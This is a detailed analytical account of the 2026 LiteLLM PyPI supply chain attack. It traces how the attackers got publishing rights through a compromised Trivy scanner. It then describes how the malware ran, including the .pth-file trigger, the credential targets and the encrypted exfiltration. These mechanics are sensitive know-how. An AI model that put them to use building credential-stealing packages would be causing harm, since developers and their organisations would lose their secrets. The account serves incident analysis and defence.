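# The LiteLLM supply chain attack of March 2026

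## What LiteLLM is and how its packages reach users

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects applications to AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download most Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a machine for passwords, access keys and tokens and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM did not own. Security researchers call this a supply chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they already trust and install. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) acknowledges that attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, when the project's own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

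### One format for many AI providers

AI companies sell access to their models over the internet. A customer's program sends a request together with an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account, and the company's servers return the model's answer. Each provider has its own request format, its own way of logging in and its own error messages, so a program written for OpenAI's models needs changes before it can use Anthropic's. LiteLLM removes most of that work. The programmer writes every request in OpenAI's format, and the library translates it for any of more than 100 providers, then converts the answer back. This short program, adapted from LiteLLM's *Getting Started*, puts one question to models from three companies:

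```python
from litellm import completion

question = [{"role": "user", "content": "What is a wheel?"}]

for name in ["openai/gpt-6.1-sol",
             "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5",
             "vertex_ai/gemini-3.1-pro-preview"]:
    answer = completion(model=name, messages=question)
    print(answer.choices[0].message.content)
```

Only the model's name changes between calls, but the program needs an API key for OpenAI, another for Anthropic and login details for Google's cloud. Programmers usually store such secrets in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any code running in that program can read them, including code from a package the programmer has never read.

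BerriAI develops LiteLLM, and its staff also call the company LiteLLM. It published the first version on PyPI in July 2023. The project page for BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026) lists Stripe and Netflix as adopters, along with Google and OpenAI toolkits for building AI agents. LiteLLM also reaches people who never chose it through those toolkits.

Published download figures differ. The statistics site pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) counted 96,969,554 downloads in the 30 days to 15 November 2026, or about 3.2 million a day, and 3.53 billion since the project began. For the spring, the security company Snyk gave 3.4 million a day, while *Incident Report*, which PyPI's security staff wrote in April, gave 15 to 20 million a week, or 2.1 to 2.9 million a day. These differences matter less than the fact that none of the figures counts users. The pepy.tech count includes automated systems, many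 of which install every package afresh each time they run, so one company can account for thousands of downloads in a week.

### The SDK and the proxy

The program above uses LiteLLM as an SDK (software development kit), a library inside the programmer's own code. BerriAI also offers LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that receives requests from many applications and passes them on to the AI providers. BerriAI and many of its customers call the proxy a gateway. A developer working on one application usually wants the SDK. The proxy suits a company where dozens of teams use AI models and somebody has to control access and track spending.

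In LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, an administrator starts the proxy server and enters the company's API key for each provider, so the proxy holds all of these secrets. The administrator then creates virtual keys, which work only on that proxy, and gives them to colleagues and applications instead of the real keys. Each virtual key can have its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. When an application sends a request, the proxy checks the virtual key and forwards the request using the company's real key for that provider. If a virtual key leaks, the administrator can cancel it without affecting other users.

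The arrangement keeps provider keys off employees' laptops but gathers them all in one place. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in the proxy's database, but the proxy has to decrypt them to use them. The encryption key must therefore be available to the running server, and the standard setup writes it to the same file as the master key, the password that gives full control of the proxy. This encryption helps if a thief copies only the database, but does little against malicious code running inside the proxy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) notes that one compromised gateway exposes a broader set of credentials than a typical application would.

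### From source code to PyPI

LiteLLM's source code is public on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review changes to it. Most users instead install a package that a build pipeline has made from the source. A build pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), is an automated system that copies the source onto a temporary machine, installs the tools it needs, runs tests and security scans, packs the code into files and uploads them for users to install. Some of those tools come from outsiders. In March 2026 LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner from the company Aqua Security, which left the pipeline itself open to a supply chain attack.

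Developers usually upload each release to PyPI as both a source code archive and a wheel. A wheel is a ready-made package with the extension .whl, which an installer can unpack straight into the directory where Python looks for libraries. PyPI's *Library to easily interface with LLM API providers*, an early LiteLLM release page, offers both files and lists a hash for the wheel. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Every wheel also contains a list of its files with their hashes, so an installer can detect whether they were damaged or tampered with after the wheel was built.

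PyPI checks that an uploader has permission before it accepts a new version of a package. In March, LiteLLM's pipeline authenticated with a publishing token, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it upload new versions. The token worked from any computer and remained valid until someone cancelled it. PyPI did not check that an uploaded wheel matched the source on GitHub, so anyone with the token could skip the pipeline, including its tests and scans, and publish a wheel containing anything. The wheel's hashes would still be correct, because the attacker would have computed them from the malicious files. The attackers obtained LiteLLM's token through a compromised copy of Trivy.

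LiteLLM no longer publishes in this way. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes a pipeline that keeps testing and release in separate repositories and uses Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces the stored token with short-lived permission for a named build pipeline. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that by the autumn a release also normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it.

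### How an installer chooses a version

On the user's side, a program such as pip or uv fetches packages from PyPI. The user gives it a list of requirements, and a component called the version resolver works out which version of each package to install. It looks for a combination that satisfies every requirement and, unless told otherwise, takes the newest version that fits. A project's requirements might contain this line:

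```
litellm>=1.80
```

The line accepts version 1.80 or later. A resolver starting on an empty machine at 10:30 UTC on 24 March 2026 would have selected 1.82.6, which BerriAI had released two days earlier. According to Snyk's timeline, the attackers uploaded 1.82.7 at 10:39 and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Without any change to the project, the same line would have selected 1.82.7 at 10:45 and 1.82.8 at 11:00. A bare `litellm` with no version number behaves the same way, as does the install command in LiteLLM's own introductory guide, `uv add litellm`.

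BerriAI had published seven versions between 1 and 22 March, so the timing of another one two days later would not have looked odd.

A requirement that pins an exact version, such as `litellm==1.82.6` in LiteLLM's *SDK Quickstart*, installs that version for as long as PyPI keeps the file, so it would have installed 1.82.6 throughout the morning of the attack. Many users restrict versions like this. Pepy.tech's figures show that installers downloaded 1.82.6 about 7.4 million times in the three months to mid-November, long after newer releases had replaced it. Without a version restriction, they would have installed a newer release. PyPI's staff estimated from the rate of downloads during the attack that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time.

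An unpinned requirement is most dangerous where software is reinstalled often. If a laptop already has a suitable version, pip normally keeps it. But when a build pipeline starts each run on an empty machine, pip must check PyPI every time, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

Users also need to know that they have LiteLLM before they can pin it. Many receive it as a transitive dependency, a package that the installer adds because another package needs it. If a programmer pins a toolkit for building AI agents to one exact version, but the toolkit requires `litellm>=1.80`, the resolver still takes the newest LiteLLM. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* reports one such case from 24 March, in which a developer's code editor started a small local server and the installer fetched a LiteLLM release only minutes old, although he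 had not asked for LiteLLM.

The toolkit's makers have a reason not to pin LiteLLM to an exact version. If one package required exactly LiteLLM 1.82.5 and another exactly 1.82.6, no resolver could install the two packages together. Library authors therefore tend to specify ranges and leave the choice of exact versions to whoever assembles the final application. BerriAI does the same in LiteLLM 1.110.4, which accepts any version of OpenAI's library from 2.20.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0.

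A lock file records those exact choices. A program such as uv resolves all the requirements once and writes down the exact version and hash of every package it selected, including transitive dependencies. Later installs use that record and reject any file whose hash differs. PyPI's staff warn that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a real lock file, because it records version numbers without hashes. A lock file also preserves whatever the resolver selected at the time, so someone who created or refreshed one at 11:00 on 24 March would have recorded the malicious wheel with a valid hash.

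LiteLLM's proxy also reaches users as a Docker image, which bundles a program with the software it needs to run. BerriAI builds the official image from a list of pinned dependencies. Starting the image runs the packages already inside it, without downloading newer ones from PyPI.

### How PyPI withdraws a package

Programmers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and the index relies heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware. When a report looks serious, administrators can quarantine the project, which temporarily blocks all downloads of it. Reports from a group of trusted researchers can trigger the block automatically. Because quarantine covers the whole project, users of LiteLLM also lose access to its safe versions until administrators lift it. The time during which people could download a malicious version is its exposure window. Blocking downloads does not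 help machines that already have the malicious version. Their owners must find it, remove it and replace every secret it could have read.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what happened in March took place on private machines, so the record draws on several kinds of evidence. The maintainers' accounts, including *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a write-up of their public briefing, can show what LiteLLM's staff found in their systems and how they responded. Analysis of the malicious code, such as Snyk's, can show what the code was able to do on a machine that ran it, but not which machines did. The discoverer's recorded session and the timestamped report from his employer, FutureSearch (2026), can fix the order of events on one affected computer almost to the minute. PyPI's download logs can show how often installers fetched each file, but not whether anyone then ran it.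 Victims' statements can connect the attack to harm at a named organisation, as far as that organisation has investigated and disclosed it. A later reconstruction of exposure can estimate who might have received the malicious versions, though far fewer may have lost anything.

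## How the attackers got permission to publish

LiteLLM, PyPI and the security companies that studied the attack agree that the attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, the security scanner in its build pipeline. Their accounts differ on where and on what day the theft happened, and no published log shows a malicious copy of Trivy running on a LiteLLM machine.

### The first break-in at Trivy

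Trivy's maintainers at Aqua Security test and release it with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. GitHub Actions can start a job whenever somebody opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. The `pull_request_target` setting gives the job the project's permissions and secrets, even when the pull request comes from a stranger. If the job then runs anything the stranger supplied, the stranger can read those secrets. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, an intruder exploited a misconfigured job of this kind in late February 2026 and took a personal access token, which lets its holder act as a GitHub account's owner without a password. The token belonged to aqua-bot, an automated account that could change Aqua's repositories.

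Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. At 00:18 UTC on 27 February, somebody triggered the build system by opening and immediately closing a pull request. Unauthorised use of the token began at 12:01 the same day, and at 00:14 on 1 March the intruder deleted Trivy's releases in bulk. GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most* blames the theft of the token on a bot called hackerbot-claw, but the logs show that account's pull request at 03:17 on 28 February, about fifteen hours after the token was first misused. Trend Micro names a different account, MegaGame10418.

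Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and began rotating its secrets, which meant replacing them and cancelling the old ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concedes that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and left the attackers with credentials that still worked. GitHub's advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), which draws on the Trivy maintainers' own audit log, says the maintainers replaced the secrets over a few days instead of all at once, so an attacker with one valid token could have used it to read the new secrets as they appeared. In an early analysis, *20 Days Later* (2026), Boost Security instead suspected that nobody had cancelled the token stolen in February. Aqua has not identified the credential that survived.

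### What the attackers did on 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers pushed a new version label, v0.69.4, to Trivy's repository, which started Trivy's release system. The change behind the label replaced the step that copies source code onto the build machine with a forgery that also downloaded malicious files from an address resembling Aqua's. The release system compiled those files into the program and published it through the usual channels, including GitHub's download page, Docker Hub and Linux packages. Nothing malicious entered the main branch of Trivy's source code, so anyone who built the scanner from that branch got a clean copy. According to GitHub's advisory, version 0.69.4 was available to download from 18:22 to about 21:42 UTC.

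The attackers also tampered with trivy-action, a ready-made step that projects add to their GitHub Actions jobs to run Trivy. Projects normally refer to such a step by a tag, a movable label for one state of the code. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a companion step, setup-trivy. (Boost Security counted 75 of 76 trivy-action tags, and both 75 and 76 appear in Aqua Security's report.) Projects that used these tags began running the attackers' code at their next build, even if they had changed nothing. The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original change to make the forgeries look old. According to Aqua, the altered script was 204 lines long. About half of it stole secrets and the rest ran the genuine scan, so the job finished with normal results. Trivy-action stayed malicious until about 05:40 on 20 March.

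Three days later, at 15:43 on 22 March, the attackers uploaded two more malicious Trivy images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, directly to Docker Hub, using credentials they had stolen separately. That evening they made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

The official record of the Trivy compromise is CVE-2026-33634. A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) keeps an entry for each. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* lists a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which GitHub assigned. SOCRadar reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw on 26 March to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The NVD entry does not independently confirm Aqua's account, because its description repeats the Trivy advisory almost word for word, including the passage on the faulty rotation.

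NVD published that entry at 22:16 UTC on 23 March, twelve hours before the first malicious LiteLLM upload. It advised anyone whose pipeline might have run a compromised version to replace every secret the pipeline could reach. Aqua had published its own guidance on 20 March. If LiteLLM had replaced its publishing token and cancelled the old one at any point between then and the upload, the attackers' copy would have stopped working. But LiteLLM's staff would first have had to suspect that one of their own jobs had run the compromised version.

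### LiteLLM's explanation

At the town hall three days after the attack, Dholakia and Jaff named three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. All of its steps ran on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and shared one environment. The secrets for publishing releases were stored in that environment as fixed values. The step that scanned the code for security flaws installed Trivy without specifying a version.

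The shared environment gave programs access to secrets they didn't need. LiteLLM's scanning job, for example, had permission to publish, which a scanner does not need. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined the job's logs and counted more than 230 secrets within its reach. That count is a little high because some of the items, such as cloud region names and a timeout, are ordinary settings. The rest include passwords for PyPI and Docker Hub, two GitHub tokens, database addresses and keys for dozens of AI providers. CircleCI hides the values when it displays a log, but programs inside the job receive the real ones.

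The thief could use the fixed publishing token until someone cancelled it. PyPI has required publishers to set up two-factor authentication since the beginning of 2024, but anyone with a valid token can upload without the second factor.

The third weakness let the thief in. LiteLLM's configuration installed the scanner with this line:

```
sudo apt-get install -y trivy
```

The program apt-get installs software on some versions of Linux and, like pip, takes the newest version its sources offer unless the command specifies another. A job that ran this line while those sources offered 0.69.4 would have installed the malicious scanner on a machine that already held LiteLLM's secrets. According to Aqua's analysis, the malicious scanner ran the real scan and the theft at the same time. It collected the environment variables, searched the disk for stored credentials, then encrypted the results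 and sent them to the attackers. With the publishing token among those results, the attackers no longer needed the pipeline, which fits LiteLLM's finding that they bypassed its official release process.

Naming version 0.69.3 in that line would have kept the malicious scanner out of the job. If releases had run in a separate environment, the scanner could still have stolen test keys, but nothing that would have let the attackers publish a package.

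### Which build service, and on which day

Boost Security checked this explanation against a sample of runs from 19 to 24 March. In every one, apt-get had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. Boost concluded that the malicious program had not arrived by this route, and suggested that a developer or some other job had downloaded 0.69.4 from GitHub or run the Docker image.

A sample of runs can't support that conclusion. The Trivy advisory and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) both list packages of the type apt-get installs among the malicious files. The packages were available for less than three and a half hours, so one job on the evening of 19 March could have picked up 0.69.4 while the jobs before and after it got 0.69.3. Boost gives no times for most of the runs it checked, so its result weakens LiteLLM's explanation but doesn't refute it.

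Several security companies, including Snyk and Xygeni (in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*), say instead that the attackers took the token from a GitHub Actions runner, the temporary machine that carries out a GitHub Actions job. Snyk's account is inconsistent, because it says LiteLLM installed Trivy through apt but lost the token to the compromised trivy-action. Installing the scanner through apt does not involve trivy-action. Boost Security also searched LiteLLM's GitHub workflows and found no use of trivy-action, so the 76 redirected tags had no obvious way to affect the company. The confusion may have started with LiteLLM, since a maintainer wrote during the first hours that the token had been stored in the company's "github project".

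The evidence better supports CircleCI as the source of the token. LiteLLM knew where it kept its token, and the variable names in Boost's logs show PyPI credentials in CircleCI. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline*, a later reconstruction, also places the release credentials in the shared CircleCI environment.

The date is harder. Snyk has LiteLLM's pipeline running the compromised scanner on 24 March, the day of the malicious uploads. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP Attack day 6 Backdoors LiteLLM* puts the theft on 19 or 20 March, and Boost leaves open any day from 19 to 24 March. The hours in GitHub's advisory allow a test of these dates:

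| Source of Trivy | Malicious from and to (UTC) | Sign that LiteLLM used it |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0.69.4, including Linux packages | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 | The scanning job used apt-get, but sampled runs got 0.69.3 |
| trivy-action | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | Boost Security found none |
| Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 | None reported |

By the morning of 24 March, all these sources had been clean for more than a day, so a job that installed a fresh copy of Trivy that morning would have received a safe version. According to the advisory, some compromised copies may have survived in caches, and Trend Micro found that the Docker images had spread to other companies' mirrors, but nothing connects LiteLLM to a cache or a mirror. Snyk is therefore probably wrong to date the theft of the token to 24 March, which is when the attackers used it.

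Xygeni dates LiteLLM's last clean release before the attack, 1.82.6, to 06:35 UTC on 22 March. This was after Aqua had cleaned up trivy-action and about nine hours before the new Docker images appeared, so the pipeline run that produced 1.82.6 most likely installed a clean Trivy. This is less certain if the pipeline used the Docker image, because Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who pulled the `latest` image at any time between 19 and 23 March. LiteLLM later compared the published 1.82.6 with its source code and found that they matched.

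The attackers could easily have had the token by 22 March. They would have had no reason to interfere with LiteLLM's own releases, and Boost thought they had collected more credentials than they had time to use.

If the attackers got in through the scanning job, they probably stole the token between 18:22 and 21:42 on 19 March. This is inferred from when the malicious scanner was available, and the timing is less certain if Boost is right about a developer's computer. Outside GitHub Actions, the scanner also installed a script that kept checking in with the attackers for more programs to run, so they might have taken the token days later from a laptop that stayed switched on.

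### The maintainer's GitHub account

On 24 March the attackers also controlled `krrishdholakia`, the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia. A PyPI token could not have given them access to it. The evidence about the GitHub account is much firmer, because GitHub publishes a running record of public activity and Boost Security keeps a searchable archive of it.

At 12:49 UTC somebody used the account to close the public warning about the malicious package. That alone might have been a maintainer's bad decision, but seven minutes later the same account changed the descriptions of 15 company repositories to "teampcp owns BerriAI" within three seconds. TeamPCP is the group that claimed the attack. Between 12:58 and 13:01 the account made 70 private repositories public in alphabetical order, too fast for anyone to have done it by hand. One of them contained a private key for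 creating LiteLLM licences, and it was still public when Boost wrote its report. During the same minutes the attackers replaced the front pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories with their slogan.

Boost argues that this last step proves the attackers held Dholakia's personal access token, since a token for the company's repositories would not have reached his private projects. That does rule out a token limited to the company, but a stolen browser session would have given them the same access.

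Still, a stolen token is the more likely explanation, because the CircleCI job had two GitHub tokens among its variables. In an early comment on GitHub, LiteLLM's maintainers wrote that the leaked CircleCI credentials included a GitHub personal access token as well as the PyPI token. If the GitHub token was Dholakia's and had broad permissions, a single theft would explain both the uploads and the vandalism, and nobody would have needed his password. LiteLLM has not confirmed this. Dholakia and Jaff's write-up of the town hall mentions replacing maintainers' accounts only as a precaution, although an attacker had controlled the chief executive's account for at least twelve minutes.

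For a while it was unclear who was speaking for the company. About an hour after the takeover, a new account called `krrish-berri-2` posted a selfie in the incident discussion, with a handwritten sign reading "THIS IS ME 24/03/2026". Boost could not tell whether the poster was Dholakia, locked out of his own account, or an attacker mocking him. According to Snyk's timeline, a maintainer confirmed at 15:09 that the team had replaced its keys and moved to new accounts.

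It is less clear whether the attackers also controlled a maintainer's PyPI account. LiteLLM's incident page raises the possibility, and CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026) to its customers passes on a similar report. With the full account, the attackers could have created new tokens or changed who was allowed to publish, whereas a stolen token would only have let them upload. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reproduces in full an advisory that attributes the uploads to an exposed token, and PyPI's staff do the same in their own report. They run the system that accepted the uploads, so their report is better evidence on this point than LiteLLM's early guess.

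### How much the companies knew about their own breaches

The details of LiteLLM's pipeline and Aqua's credential rotation could come only from the companies themselves. Both companies gave accounts that embarrassed them, which is a reason to believe them. LiteLLM's description of its three weaknesses is also the part that outsiders could check, and Boost's logs support what it said about the crowded environment and the unpinned scanner.

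The claim that Trivy caused the theft rests on less inside knowledge than it seems to. Boost noticed that the LiteLLM maintainer who first blamed Trivy in public had linked to a page by Rami McCarthy, an independent researcher. That page drew on outside research, including some of Boost's, so the company and the researchers were citing each other. Three days later, Dholakia and Jaff still called the Trivy explanation their "present understanding". The many later articles that repeat it add almost no new observations.

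Aqua's report states that the Trivy team "identified and contained the attack" at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March. But McCarthy's timeline of that day, *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026), shows the attackers using Aqua's automated account to plant new malicious jobs at 21:31, and according to the Trivy advisory, trivy-action served malicious code until the next morning. Aqua later corrected its overall account by reporting that the attackers had returned on 22 March. Some of the technical detail in its report came from other security companies and is marked with asterisks. In *Trivy Act IV Aqua Security response*, Robert complains that a useful level of detail arrived only thirteen days after the attack.

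LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to confirm the source of the attack and examine the build and publishing systems. No findings from that work are public. LiteLLM's 30 March update to its incident page announced a new clean release but did not name a cause, and the page's status was still "Active investigation". A single line in a CircleCI log showing that a LiteLLM job installed Trivy 0.69.4 on the evening of 19 March would largely settle how and when the attackers got access.

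## What the malicious code did

The attackers used the stolen publishing token to upload two packages that were nearly identical to genuine LiteLLM. CyberInsider's *New supply chain attack hits LiteLLM with 95M monthly downloads* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 12 lines inserted into one existing file. The lines contained a long block of base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 hides code from a casual reader, but anyone can decode it without a key. Several security companies decoded the packages independently and mostly agree on what the code contained.

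Trend Micro found that the attackers had nested the hidden code in layers. A short launcher started a control program that contained two others: a collector that searched the machine for secrets, and a backdoor that let the attackers later run anything they liked.

### How each version started

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was hidden in `proxy_server.py`, the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy. Python executes a file's contents when a program imports it, so the code ran when someone started the proxy or when another program imported that file. A developer could install 1.82.7, use only the SDK and never trigger it.

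Snyk describes the trigger slightly more broadly, as any import of `litellm.proxy`, the folder that contains the module. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) names the module itself, which is more exact because Python runs a file only when it loads that file.

In 1.82.8 the attackers added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which made the code run whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, forwarded the first public report of this file, including its size of 34,628 bytes, to a security mailing list. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the same hash for `proxy_server.py` in both packages, so 1.82.8 also contained the altered proxy module. Wiz, Trend Micro and LiteLLM's incident page agree, but StepSecurity presents the two triggers as alternatives, one for each version.

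### How a .pth file runs code

Python keeps installed packages in a directory called `site-packages`. Each Python environment has its own, and developers often create a separate environment for every project. A .pth file in that directory normally lists extra folders where Python should look for modules. It can also contain code, which runs in this order:

1. Somebody starts Python in the environment, perhaps by running a program, typing a pip command or opening a code editor that uses Python to check their work.
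2. Before Python reads the program it has to run, it loads a standard module called `site`.
3. The `site` module opens every .pth file in `site-packages`.
4. It treats most lines as folder names, but executes any line that begins with the word `import`.
5. The attackers' file consisted of one such line. It started a second Python process in the background and gave it the hidden code.
6. The original program carried on without an error message.

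Boost Security notes that the only way to skip this step is to start Python with the `-S` option, which few people use. Python's developers have known about the risk for years. According to Trend Micro, they changed recent versions of Python to ignore hidden .pth files, but the attackers' file was not hidden. A proposal to stop .pth files from running code remains unresolved because some legitimate tools depend on this feature.

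The file ran in every Python process that used the affected environment, not in every Python process on the machine, as several analyses warn. There may be no difference on a server with one shared Python installation, but there often is on a developer's laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the recorded session of the engineer who found the malware, shows that his laptop had the malicious LiteLLM in an environment that a tool had created for an editor plug-in. His main project used version 1.70.4 in a different environment and was unaffected.

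### Why infected machines ran out of memory

The background process that stole the secrets was written in Python and used the same environment. When it started, it also loaded `site`, read the .pth file and launched another background process. The next one did the same before any of them had begun to search for secrets.

That alone would have produced an endless chain. The chain also branched, because the control program started another copy of Python to run the collector, and that copy read the .pth file too. A search could take minutes, so new processes started faster than old ones finished, and each took up memory. Programmers call this a fork bomb. The FutureSearch engineer counted about 11,000 processes before he forced his laptop to shut down.

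StepSecurity reproduced the effect by running the package on a standard GitHub build machine with two processor cores and 7 GB of memory. The job hung until it timed out. On a larger machine, the code got further before exhausting the available resources. Searching thousands of folders and waiting for cloud addresses that never responded added to the load. StepSecurity also blames the encryption, but this is less convincing because the code used the slow kind of encryption only on a 32-byte key.

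FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls the fork bomb a bug in the malware, and other analysts agree. The attackers had suppressed error messages and disguised the backdoor as a system service, so they had little reason to crash the machines they were stealing from. The crash led to the malware's discovery the same morning.

Version 1.82.7 did not have this bug. It contained no .pth file, and none of the published analyses shows the collector or the backdoor importing the proxy module, so nothing would have restarted its background processes. It ran on fewer machines but would have been much harder to notice.

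### Whether the code ran during installation

Sources disagree on whether installing the compromised package was enough to run the malware. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*, an online tool for checking affected packages, says the .pth file ran whenever Python started, "including pip install itself". PyPI's report also says the malware "ran on install", and Snyk gives a similar warning. According to StepSecurity, installation only writes the file to disk, and no malicious code runs until Python next starts.

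StepSecurity is right that an ordinary `pip install` does not run the malicious code. Pip is a Python program, and Python reads the .pth files in the environment only when it starts. Pip downloads and unpacks the wheel after that, so `litellm_init.pth` reaches `site-packages` too late for the running pip process to execute it. Unpacking the wheel does not execute its contents either, because wheels cannot carry installation scripts. In StepSecurity's test, the suspicious network connections appeared after the installation, in the step that imported LiteLLM.

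The next use of pip could still trigger the malware. An installer would also have run the code before finishing if it started another copy of Python after unpacking the package, for instance to prepare the package's files for faster loading.

The delay between installing LiteLLM and the malicious code running was often too short to help anyone. On the FutureSearch laptop, a tool called uvx downloaded LiteLLM and immediately launched the program that needed it. A build pipeline that installs its packages and then runs its tests behaves in much the same way. But if somebody built a container image on the morning of 24 March and deleted it without starting it, the malicious code ran only if the build itself ran Python again after installing LiteLLM.

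PyPI's phrase was probably loose wording. The same sentence covers Telnyx, a telephone-services package the attackers compromised three days later. Datadog Security Labs found that the malicious Telnyx versions ran when a program imported them.

### What the collector looked for

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, give the fullest published list of targets. The two researchers work for the software security company JFrog. Most of their list falls into these groups:

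| Kind of secret | Examples of what the code searched for |
|---|---|
| Program settings | All environment variables, and the `.env` files in which developers store API keys |
| Access to other machines | SSH keys, which let their holder log in to remote computers, and VPN settings |
| Cloud accounts | Login details for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure |
| Source code and publishing | Git passwords, and tokens for the JavaScript package index npm |
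| Containers | Docker passwords, Kubernetes settings and tokens |
| Databases | Passwords for PostgreSQL, MySQL, MongoDB and Redis |
| Build systems | Settings for Jenkins, GitLab, Travis and Terraform |
| Website security | Private keys for encrypted web connections |
| Typed commands | Command histories, which often contain passwords |
| Messaging | Slack and Discord addresses that let a program post messages |
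| Cryptocurrency | Wallet files and keys for Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana and others |
| System accounts | Scrambled login passwords and records of recent logins |

Trend Micro counts more than 50 categories of secret in one passage and more than 15 types of credential in another, because the total depends on how finely the list is divided. The first row matters most for LiteLLM's users, who usually keep their AI providers' keys in `.env` files. The collector looked for these files up to six folders deep in the places where Linux machines usually store users' files and web applications.

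The collector also requested secrets over the network. A machine rented from AWS can get temporary credentials from an internal metadata service, so its owner doesn't have to store a password on it. The collector requested these credentials and used them to list the secrets in AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords for other programs. It then requested the value of each secret. A company that kept its passwords in this service instead of in files could therefore still have them stolen if the infected machine had permission to read them.

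StepSecurity says the code also took values from AWS Parameter Store, but the only Parameter Store request it names returns a list of entries without their values. Owners would still be wise to replace those secrets, because the attackers could have used the stolen credentials to fetch the values later.

The collector could read only what the user account running it could read. On a well-run server, for example, an ordinary account cannot open the file of hashed system passwords. Programs inside containers often run with full administrator rights, which removes that protection within the container.

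Kaspersky's research site Securelist concludes that the attackers were mainly after servers that held secrets for services such as AWS, Kubernetes and npm. The code is consistent with this, since its most elaborate parts deal with AWS and Kubernetes, and several stages work only on Linux, which most servers run. But the code also targeted command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, so the attackers were prepared to steal from laptops too.

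Trend Micro is almost certainly wrong that the collector activated only if it detected a setting found on GitHub's build machines. No other published decoding describes such a check, and the malware plainly ran on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop, so a machine outside a build pipeline is not necessarily safe. Trend Micro may have carried the detail over from the group's attack on npm users, which it covers in the same article.

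### Encryption and upload

The control program saved the collector's findings in a temporary file and encrypted them before sending them. It generated a random session key and used it to encrypt the data with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It then encrypted the session key with RSA, a method in which data encrypted with a public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key. The attackers put their public key in the package and kept the private key. Investigators found the same public key in the group's other attacks.

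The program packed the encrypted data and the encrypted session key into an archive called `tpcp.tar.gz` and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain registered on 23 March. The name would have looked normal in the network logs of a company that used LiteLLM.

Victims who find the archive on a disk or in recorded network traffic cannot decrypt it, because the public key in the malicious package can only encrypt. They therefore can't check which passwords the attackers received and replace only those. However, the unencrypted session key had to exist on the machine while the program was building the archive, and Snyk lists a file called `session.key` among the temporary files to look for. If a machine crashed during that process, an investigator might recover the key, or even the unencrypted data.

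The upload could also fail. The excerpt that Korolevski and Polkovnychenko published shows that the program used the command-line tools openssl to encrypt the data and curl to send it. If either was missing, as curl is from many slimmed-down containers, the program silently abandoned the upload. A firewall that blocked unknown addresses would have had the same effect. Neither problem would have undone the changes the collector had already made to the machine.

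Researchers disagree about where 1.82.7 sent stolen data. Wiz reports that it used `checkmarx.zone`, a domain that imitates the security company Checkmarx, and FutureSearch's checking tool lists the same domain. StepSecurity decoded both malicious versions and found `models.litellm.cloud` in each. Trend Micro found both domains in both versions, but only the backdoor used `checkmarx.zone`. FutureSearch gives the exact page that the backdoor visited, so it probably mistook the backdoor's address for the upload address. Wiz's account is harder to dismiss because Wiz examined the package itself. Anyone checking old network logs should search for both domains.

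### The backdoor

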